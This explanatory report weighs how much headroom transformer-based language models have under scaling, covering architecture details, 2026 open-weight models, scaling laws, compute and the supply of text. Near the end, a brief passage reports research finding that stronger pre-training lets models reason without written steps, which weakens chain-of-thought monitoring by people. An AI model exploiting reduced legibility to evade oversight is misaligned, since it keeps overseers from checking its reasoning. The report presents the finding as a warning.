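# How far current deep-learning components can take AI without new architectures

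## What the components are and what the dispute is about

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task by adjusting a very large set of numbers, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Developers now build nearly all leading AI systems from a few standard components. The best known is the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Others include a training procedure called gradient descent and, for language, the task of predicting the next piece of text.

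Researchers disagree about how far these components can go. Some expect large further gains while the architecture, meaning the arrangement of computations inside the network, stays essentially the same. Headroom is the improvement still possible in this way. Others expect a plateau, a lasting slowdown despite continued spending and effort, until somebody finds a different architecture or way of learning. Much of the argument depends on what counts as different, and judging that requires knowing what the components do.

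### Weights, tokens and loss

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying lists of numbers (vectors) by tables of numbers (matrices). The entries in the matrices are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, change during training, and normally stay fixed while people use the model.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token, using a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss at a single position is 1.39 if the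 model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, zero if it gave it a probability of one, and 10.8 if it gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, L. After each batch of text, the training software works backwards through the model's arithmetic to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The software then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. In practice, an optimiser such as Adam or the newer Muon refines the rule for choosing each step.

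The computation needed for training is easy to estimate. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues therefore count about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per training token. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

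Training a model to predict large amounts of text in this way is called pre-training, and it is the first and broadest stage. Developers call everything that follows post-training. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### One transformer layer

Before 2017 the leading language systems were recurrent networks, which process a text one position at a time because each step depends on the result of the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced that procedure with one that processes all positions of a training text at once, which graphics processors do well. The paper's largest model trained in three and a half days on eight of these chips and set a new record in English-to-French translation.

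A transformer first looks up a vector for each token. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that have the same form but different weights. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

In the attention part, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on. A high result marks a good match. A function called softmax then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the average of the values in those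 proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the d under the root is the length of a single key, which in practice is much shorter than the token's full vector. The root is there for a practical reason. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the key's length. For keys of length 128, typical scores would run to 11 or so in either direction, softmax would put almost everything on one token, and the gradient would nearly vanish. Dividing by the root brings the scores back to ordinary size.

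A layer runs this operation many times in parallel, with different weights each time, and each copy is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads with keys of length 64, and GPT-3 has 96 with keys of length 128. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. A language model that generates text from left to right also needs a mask, which sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax so that no token's output depends on text after it.

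The feed-forward part multiplies each token's vector by a matrix that lengthens it, usually to four times its original length. It then sets all negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix that shortens it again. Setting the negatives to zero matters because without it, the two matrices could be replaced by a single one.

Two other techniques make it possible to stack dozens of these layers. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, giving x + f(x), so the gradient has a direct route back to the early layers. Normalisation rescales the vectors so that their entries don't become too large or too small as they pass through the layers. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each part. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) records that by the time of GPT-3, OpenAI was normalising before each part instead.

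Attention alone does not account for word order, so the 2017 design adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. Softmax then converts those scores into probabilities, and the loss is computed from them.

### Counting the weights

The number of weights in such a model depends almost entirely on d and the number of layers. In each layer, the query, key and value matrices and the matrix that merges the heads have d × d weights each, for a total of 4d². The feed-forward part has one d × 4d matrix and one 4d × d matrix, for a total of 8d². A layer therefore has about 12d² weights, two thirds of them in the feed-forward part.

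Each GPT-3 layer has 12 × 12,288², or 1.81 billion, parameters, so its 96 layers hold 174 billion. The table of token vectors adds about 0.6 billion. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a total of 175 billion.

The split of weights between depth and width seems to matter little. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model of 6 very wide layers with one of 48 narrower layers and found losses within 3% of each other.

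### Refinements since 2017

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with models from 2024 and 2025. He remarks on how similar their structure still is and asks whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". Nearly every part of the transformer layer has changed in some way, though.

Some of the changes are small. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so position affects their dot product only through the distance between the two tokens. RMSNorm simplifies normalisation by dividing a vector by the root mean square of its entries, without the older step of subtracting the mean. A gated feed-forward layer, commonly SwiGLU, computes two widened vectors and multiplies them entry by entry, so that the first controls how much of the second gets through.

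Attention has changed more, because of what it costs on long texts. Every token scores every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. The model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it writes. A model of GPT-3's dimensions with full attention in every layer would store 2 × 96 × 12,288 numbers per token, about 4.7 megabytes at two bytes each, or 4.7 terabytes for a text of a million tokens. Developers have attacked this store, known as the KV cache, from several directions:

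- Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses keys and values into a shorter vector and stores only that.
- Sliding-window attention restricts a layer to the most recent few hundred or few thousand tokens. It saves scoring as well as storage.
- Sparse attention limits which earlier tokens a layer scores in full. In the form that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek developed, a small learned indexer first picks the most promising ones.

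The basic idea of sparse attention is not recent. GPT-3 already alternated full layers with layers that attended to only a band of tokens.

Mixture of experts replaces a layer's single large feed-forward network with dozens or hundreds of smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, sixteen times as many as GPT-3, but uses 104 billion per token, fewer than GPT-3 used.

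Linear attention departs furthest from the 2017 layer. A head keeps one matrix S of fixed size instead of every past key and value. When a token arrives, the head adds the product of its value and its key, S ← S + vkᵀ, and reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query, Sq. Memory no longer grows with the text, and the compute needed for each new token stays constant. But a matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of separate items, and older entries become less distinct. Gated DeltaNet, one of the more successful versions, reduces this problem by letting old content fade and by subtracting what the matrix currently returns for a key before writing the new value. Mamba, from a related family called state-space models, also carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next.

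Developers build a hybrid by mixing linear layers with a smaller number of full attention layers, which can still retrieve an exact detail from far back in the input. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) summarises the Kimi team's own comparison, in which three linear layers to each full attention layer worked best for a given compute budget and an even split did nearly as well.

### Open-weight models of 2026

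Companies that release a model's weights generally have to reveal its architecture too, since nobody could run the model otherwise. The table draws on the fact sheets for these models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. "Active" weights are those the model uses to process a single token.

| Model (2026) | Total weights | Active weights | Layers that move information between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
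| Qwen3.5 (February) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 45 linear (Gated DeltaNet), 15 full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 with compressed attention |
| Granite 4.1 30B (April) | 30 billion | all | 64 grouped-query attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 48 Mamba-2, 12 grouped-query attention |
| Mistral Large 4 (October) | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 72 latent attention with sparse selection |
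| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear (Kimi Delta Attention), 24 sparse attention |

Almost all the large models use mixture of experts; IBM's Granite is the only one in the table that doesn't. There is much less agreement about attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design meant to "retain the Transformer", but it lists changes to most of the Transformer's parts. One type of layer merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens and attends to only a selection of the merged entries. Another merges them far more heavily and attends to all the merged entries. The design also widens the residual connection into several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes from layer to layer. Each row and column of that matrix must sum to one, which keeps the signal from growing over many layers. At a million tokens of context, the model needs 27% of the computation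 per token and a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek's previous design needed.

When Moonshot AI announced K3 under its Kimi brand, it claimed about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the model's predecessor (Kimi, 2026). That figure includes gains from better data and training recipes, so it does not measure the architecture alone. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of a smaller model the company released the year before, and finds that most of its unusual parts are more efficient substitutes for standard ones. The exception is what the company calls attention residuals. An ordinary network adds the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight, whereas K3 computes how much weight each layer should give to each earlier layer's output. K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use no position encoding, while Mistral Large 4 keeps a rotary form in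 three layers out of four.

Other designs in Raschka's gallery reuse layers. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese developer Zhipu announced in November, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token. Simple designs are also still in use. Granite 4.1 is a plain stack of grouped-query attention with rotary positions, and IBM sought its improvements in post-training. The Chinese company MiniMax tried linear attention but returned to regular attention because, according to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, accuracy had dropped in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Kimi, Qwen and NVIDIA have since built large models mostly out of layers with a fixed-size state, so MiniMax's difficulty with the technique is not a general barrier.

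No comparable record exists for the strongest closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their current systems. LLM Switchboard's *Model architectures*, a catalogue of designs, lists these details as "undisclosed". *The Post-Transformer Era*, an essay on possible successors, puts Gemini 3 at one trillion parameters without giving a source. Without published designs, people have to infer what these models contain from older publications, prices and speeds, the word "transformer" in the name GPT, and open models that perform nearly as well. The open models are probably the best evidence. Kimi concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the gap is small on many tests. A secret architecture is evidently not necessary to come close to the closed models' performance, though a closed laboratory may have one.

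### Five levels of change

Improvements to an AI system can be divided into five levels, from shallowest to deepest, by how much of the system they change.

1. Using a model as it is. The weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer, which gets models to reason their way through problems that they would otherwise answer at once. Showing the model a few worked examples in its input is another case.
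2. Building software around it. A harness gives the model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model card from Kimi reports 43.5% for K3 without tools and 56.0% with them. The weights are the same in both runs.
3. Training it further. Developers change the weights and leave the design alone. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that specialises an existing Qwen model for coding agents. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 likewise kept the text architecture of K2.5 and changed the training. A new and larger copy of an old design belongs here too, since only its size and data differ.
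4. Refining a component. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced full attention with sparse attention in 24 of 93 layers. It did this by post-training the existing model, without starting again from random weights.
5. Replacing the architecture or the way of learning. Candidates include models that compose a whole passage at once by removing noise from it, and models whose weights go on changing during use.

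Headroom in the strict sense covers the first three levels. Most people who argue for it also count the fourth, where hybrids are hard to classify. Hybrids keep the tokens, the residual stack, the feed-forward experts, gradient descent and next-token prediction, so by that list they are refinements. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online textbook, takes this view, noting that developers still use full attention, but now selectively, in a few layers that retrieve and combine precise information.

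The 2017 paper gives grounds for the opposite view. Vaswani and colleagues defined the transformer as a network based "solely on attention mechanisms", without recurrence, and a linear-attention layer that updates a running state is a form of recurrence. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mamba layers outnumber attention layers four to one. Kimi's model card announces a "New Architecture", and the blogger Philipp Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, calls the hybrids a "post-transformer stack" that is already in production. DeepSeek made comparably ambitious changes but still calls its model a transformer. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its engineers split the network into two halves, let most of the prompt bypass the full computation of the second half, and attach 196 billion weights of lookup memory.

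Whether a hybrid counts as a new architecture or a refinement of the transformer is a matter of convention, but the choice affects which forecasts count as correct. Someone who predicted in 2023 that progress would require something beyond the transformer can cite Kimi K3 as proof, and so can someone who predicted that the transformer would suffice. Calling hybrids refinements fits how they were developed, by replacing one kind of layer and leaving the rest of the stack unchanged. It also makes it somewhat easier to argue that current components can take AI further.

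### The premises of each side

The case for large headroom rests on premises like these:

- Language models still turn additional scale into better results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2026, in words that Dubach quotes, "We don't see a wall."
- Earlier leaps owed more to computers, data and software than to new designs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, points to AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image recognition. Its design and training method, he argues, would have been very familiar to a specialist of 1989.
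- Pre-training is only one source of improvement. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools are others.
- When a component becomes a bottleneck, developers can replace it and keep the rest.

These arguments often come with a fallback. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* assumes for the sake of argument that language models will stall, and holds that laboratories would then try existing alternatives and resume from the same point after a short delay.

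Those who expect a plateau start from other premises:

- Useful human text is finite. "We have but one internet," as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it in 2024.
- Some weaknesses follow from the mathematics of the transformer, so more data and compute will not remove them. Dubach lists the cost of attention on long texts, a minimum rate of false statements and failures in reasoning over many steps.
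- A system that commits itself to one token after another cannot plan. This is the view of Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning.
- Today's models do not learn on the job. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called this a major bottleneck.
- The success of one design has drawn researchers away from others. Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer, describes the field as stuck in a "local minimum", a place where every small step makes matters worse although something better lies further off.

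### What critics mean by "new"

These critics want different things. Altman told students that he would bet on another architecture bringing as large a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before. He is hoping for a new network design, which could still be trained on the same text with the same loss and gradient descent. Jones's worry about a single dominant architecture is also about network design.

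LeCun's complaint about producing one token after another is more about the training objective and the way the model generates text than about the layers. Both can change while the layers stay the same. In text diffusion, for example, a model learns to remove noise from a whole passage. Developers build diffusion models out of transformer layers, although *The Post-Transformer Era* presents text diffusion as a rival to the transformer. A demand for learning on the job is about when the weights change. A model could meet this demand while keeping every matrix described above, if somebody found a reliable procedure for updating the weights during use.

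The psychologist Gary Marcus goes further and doubts that deep learning is enough by itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) may well come from deep learning, though not from language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Sutskever's position is less clear. *The Post-Transformer Era* cites him as saying that the current architecture will not scale to general intelligence, but the remark it quotes is about research habits. He says that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that the field now has more companies than ideas.

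Astral Codex Ten proposes treating the dispute as a question of ancestry. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, and step-by-step reasoning at the time of use from 2024. A critic who says that AI needs a new paradigm can then say at which of these points the successor would branch off. Altman's bet puts the branch at 2017, so the successor would keep everything that came before the transformer. Marcus would keep only part of modern deep learning and add to it from elsewhere. That is a much larger change, and no result about transformers alone could establish it or rule it out.

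## What more pre-training compute and data can still buy

Training a larger model on more text is the oldest way to improve a language model, and its gains are the easiest to forecast. The forecasts rest on a single equation that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted it to the final losses of more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

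### The scaling law

The equation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most texts could continue in more than one way. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Scale can reduce only the two penalties, so their sum is called the reducible loss.

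How fast the reducible loss falls depends on how a developer divides the compute. At six operations per weight per token, a budget of C allows any combination for which 6ND = C, and doubling the weights means halving the tokens. At the best split, moving a little compute either way no longer helps. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition for that point:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Combining this condition with 6ND = C shows that N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the penalties gives

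L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the fitted values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.154, or 70%, of the reducible loss, and a hundred times leaves 49%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in a later replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*. They used 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. One of the original paper's lead authors has since explained that the original fit differed because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The new constants raise the exponent to about 0.178, so the reducible loss falls slightly faster with compute than the original fit predicted.

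| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left, original constants | Reducible loss left, replication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 66% |
| 100 times | 49% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 35% | 29% |
| 10,000 times | 24% | 19% |

The replication also raised E, which is worse news because it leaves less loss for scaling to remove. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 under the original unrounded constants, but only 0.16, out of a total loss of 1.97, under the replication's. By the replication's estimates, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would lower the total only to 1.89.

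### Dividing the budget between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into a bigger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the weights and only 1.8 times the tokens. Laboratories followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per weight, and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, on about one. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and tokens should grow by the same factor, roughly 3.2 each for ten times the compute. At Chinchilla's scale, this means about 20 tokens per weight.

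Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher and nearly the same design, but it had a quarter of the weights and trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The improvement came from dividing compute better between model size and text, without a new architecture. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) expresses the benefit of this better split as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. The gain is 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for one the size of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights.

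Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the different answer from Kaplan's group to a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested that explanation and found that the schedule had little effect. It traced the discrepancy to three other causes: Kaplan's group had left the model's last layer out of its compute count, used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size.

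The 20-to-1 rule has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares three sets of figures for the original models' sizes, which differ by up to 15.2%, and gets essentially the same ratio from each. But estimates of the best ratio can vary with the method and text used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's formula gives 40 billion weights on one body of text, while another of his methods gives 73 billion on a different one.

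Extrapolating the formula is a bigger worry. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare, and they noticed a slight curvature in their results at high compute. As of mid-2026, the largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 850 times Chinchilla's compute. The formula also describes dense models, in which every token uses every weight, so its constants don't apply directly to the mixture-of-experts designs that now dominate.

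### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over every token in a large sample of text, and any particular skill affects only a few of those tokens. A skill can therefore jump, stall or decline while the average falls smoothly. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

Success on a whole task also follows a different curve from the loss on single tokens. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case in which the model must get all T tokens of an answer right. If the reducible loss per token is R, the model gets one token right with probability of about e^−R, and all of them with probability of about e^−RT. If T is 100 and R starts at 0.05, the model succeeds 0.7% of the time. Each hundredfold increase in compute then multiplies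 R by 0.49, and the success rate rises to 9%, 30%, 55% and 75%. As compute grows, the success rate therefore stays near zero for a long period, then rises quickly, then slows, although the loss falls by the same proportion at every step.

The assumption that tokens succeed or fail independently is crude, since a model can often notice a mistake and recover, and many questions have more than one acceptable answer. But the S-shape is well documented in real benchmark scores, and it affects how to read a benchmark that has flattened near 100%. There, the error rate is close to RT, so halving the errors requires halving R, which takes about 90 times the compute by Hoffmann's exponent (about 49 by the replication's). Fogelson and colleagues contrast two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and sees less and less difference between models as accuracy approaches its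 ceiling. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job, and every further reduction in the error rate lengthens the job they can hand over.

Ability can also rise without a change in loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch's general capability index rose over time at about half the speed of the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Most of the candidate explanations for this rise, such as reinforcement learning, come after pre-training.

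### Chips, power and money

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that pace, Hoffmann's exponent implies that reducible loss falls by 22% each year. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 per year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which together also give roughly fivefold growth in compute. The fivefold estimate is less certain than it looks, because there is little data on the closed models released since early 2025.

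This growth could slow for several reasons, one of which is that training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown 1.4-fold per year, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense because they miss too many new methods. Leading developers would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast about 3.5-fold growth, partly for this reason, and expected a further slowdown around 2029 as investment or chip factories ran short. Epoch's fivefold figure, from November 2026, does not yet show the first slowdown.

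Chip supply may matter more. According to Epoch, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading laboratories have outpaced the market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a combined share of 20% would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. If training compute grew 2.5-fold per year, the reducible loss would fall by 13% each year instead of 22%, based on Hoffmann's exponent.

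Total capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the market, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling that sum every year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. According to its *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of the companies that own most of the data centres was already on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is still growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

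Electricity looks less likely to be the first limit. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York, and OpenAI's use rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. But developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and by Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If a run achieved 40% of that across the whole site for nine months, it would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly thirty times Grok 4's training compute. The hardware for another large step in pre-training therefore exists, though a company is unlikely to devote a whole site to one run for that long.

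None of these limits causes a sudden stop. Epoch expects a squeeze but sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

### The stock of human text

By Hoffmann's formula, compute is useful only in combination with text. His group projects that a model with one trillion weights would need 21 trillion tokens of training text, and one with ten trillion weights would need 216 trillion.

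*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050. The same six researchers revised this forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gave an 80% chance that models would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The forecast changed because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the high-quality stock by five, and because training on the same text several times did less harm than they had assumed.

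Current runs probably use well under that stock, though not by a huge margin. If all of Grok 4's compute had gone into pre-training at 20 tokens per weight, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. The full stock would support a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. If compute grew fivefold per year, runs would reach that size just under three years after Grok 4, which fits the researchers' date of 2028. At 2.5-fold growth, they would take about five years.

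Those dates assume the 20-to-1 ratio, and developers often depart from it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use will prefer a smaller model trained on more text. Suppose DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at ten times the usual ratio, with 22 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens. By the replication's constants, its reducible loss would have been about 9% higher for the same training compute, but each token it generated afterwards would have taken less than a third as much compute. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about this ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, depending on demand, going to a hundred times the usual ratio can be worthwhile. Training this way lowers running costs but uses up the available text sooner.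 They project that the stock would run out in 2027 at five times the ratio and in 2025 at a hundred times.

### Stretching the stock

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed body of text is to train on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues, relying on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assume that several passes do almost no harm and multiply the effective stock of text by two to five. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this factor, so a developer can't apply it again. Hoffmann and colleagues could not have seen the effect of repetition, because none of their training runs completed a full pass through its text.

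A developer who has run out of text can also keep enlarging the model. As N grows, the first penalty in the formula shrinks toward zero, but the second, B/D^β, stays fixed. With 300 trillion tokens, the second penalty is about 0.03 by Hoffmann's constants and about 0.01 by the replication's. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model is worth up to two further orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before the gains level off. The resulting models are also expensive to run.

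Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, has no fixed limit on quantity, but its quality is a problem. A model that trains on its own unselected output mostly relearns what it already contains, including its mistakes. Selecting from that output adds something new. If a program can run the code or check the proof, the developer can discard the failures and train the next model on attempts that are better than its predecessor's average. Essays and legal advice are much harder to filter automatically. This explains why Villalobos and colleagues found reliable gains in 2024 only in relatively narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, and why they left synthetic text out of their estimate of the stock of text. Their assessment is two years old, and practice has moved faster than published measurements of how far synthetic text can replace human text in general pre-training.

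Images, video and private messages would add more data. Villalobos and colleagues thought private messages were unlikely to help at scale, for legal reasons and because competing companies hold them. They expected progress beyond 2030 to need innovations in synthetic data, other kinds of data or data efficiency. They thought some of these would succeed because investment in the problem would grow as text became the scarce input. Their expectation of success is a reasonable guess about incentives, but it is weaker evidence than the scaling law.

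### What larger runs have returned

In 2025 the evidence on returns to pre-training was mixed. After the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5, a very large model, Redwood asked whether these returns were "mostly dead" or whether the increase in compute had been too small to produce a large improvement. The publication Transformer reported an Epoch estimate that GPT-5, released later, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Transformer gave two reasons to think the drop was temporary: data centres take time to build, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

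OpenAI has since released its own measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should publish the loss of their base models as a common yardstick. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his figures for log-perplexity, another name for the loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss fell nearly twice as much after GPT-4 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the decline steepened in 2026. Raschka, who describes the test material as held-out code, concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training still improves models. Longer written reasoning cannot explain the improvement, because it does not lower the loss.

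OpenAI gives these figures without the compute used to reach them, and that compute is hard to estimate because the loss of a perfect predictor on this code, the E of the formula, is unknown. If E were 0.5, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 19 times the compute at Hoffmann's exponent. If E were 0.7, it would take about 3,400 times. Better methods may also account for much of the improvement. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses some of its layers as GLM-5.4 does. The series is strong evidence against a plateau in pre-training as a whole, but only weak evidence about how much more compute alone would help. Pachocki expects the next gains to come partly from new ideas, and considers an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training conceivable as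 early as 2027. He also expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

There is also evidence that lower loss improves reasoning as well as next-token prediction. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without writing out any steps. This removes the benefit of long written reasoning and so shows more clearly what pre-training contributes. Performance closely tracked the base model's loss, and some architecture changes also improved it. The researchers see the result mainly as a warning, because people supervise these systems partly by reading their written reasoning, and there is less to read when a model needs fewer written steps.

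## How much past progress came from architecture, scale and data

The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen because of more compute, better training text and better methods, but the company has not published enough to separate their effects. Researchers have tried to do so for older and smaller models. If progress came mostly from enlarging and refining one design, it could continue in the same way, but if it came mostly from switching to that design, the next large gain may require another new design.

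### Expressing a better method as compute

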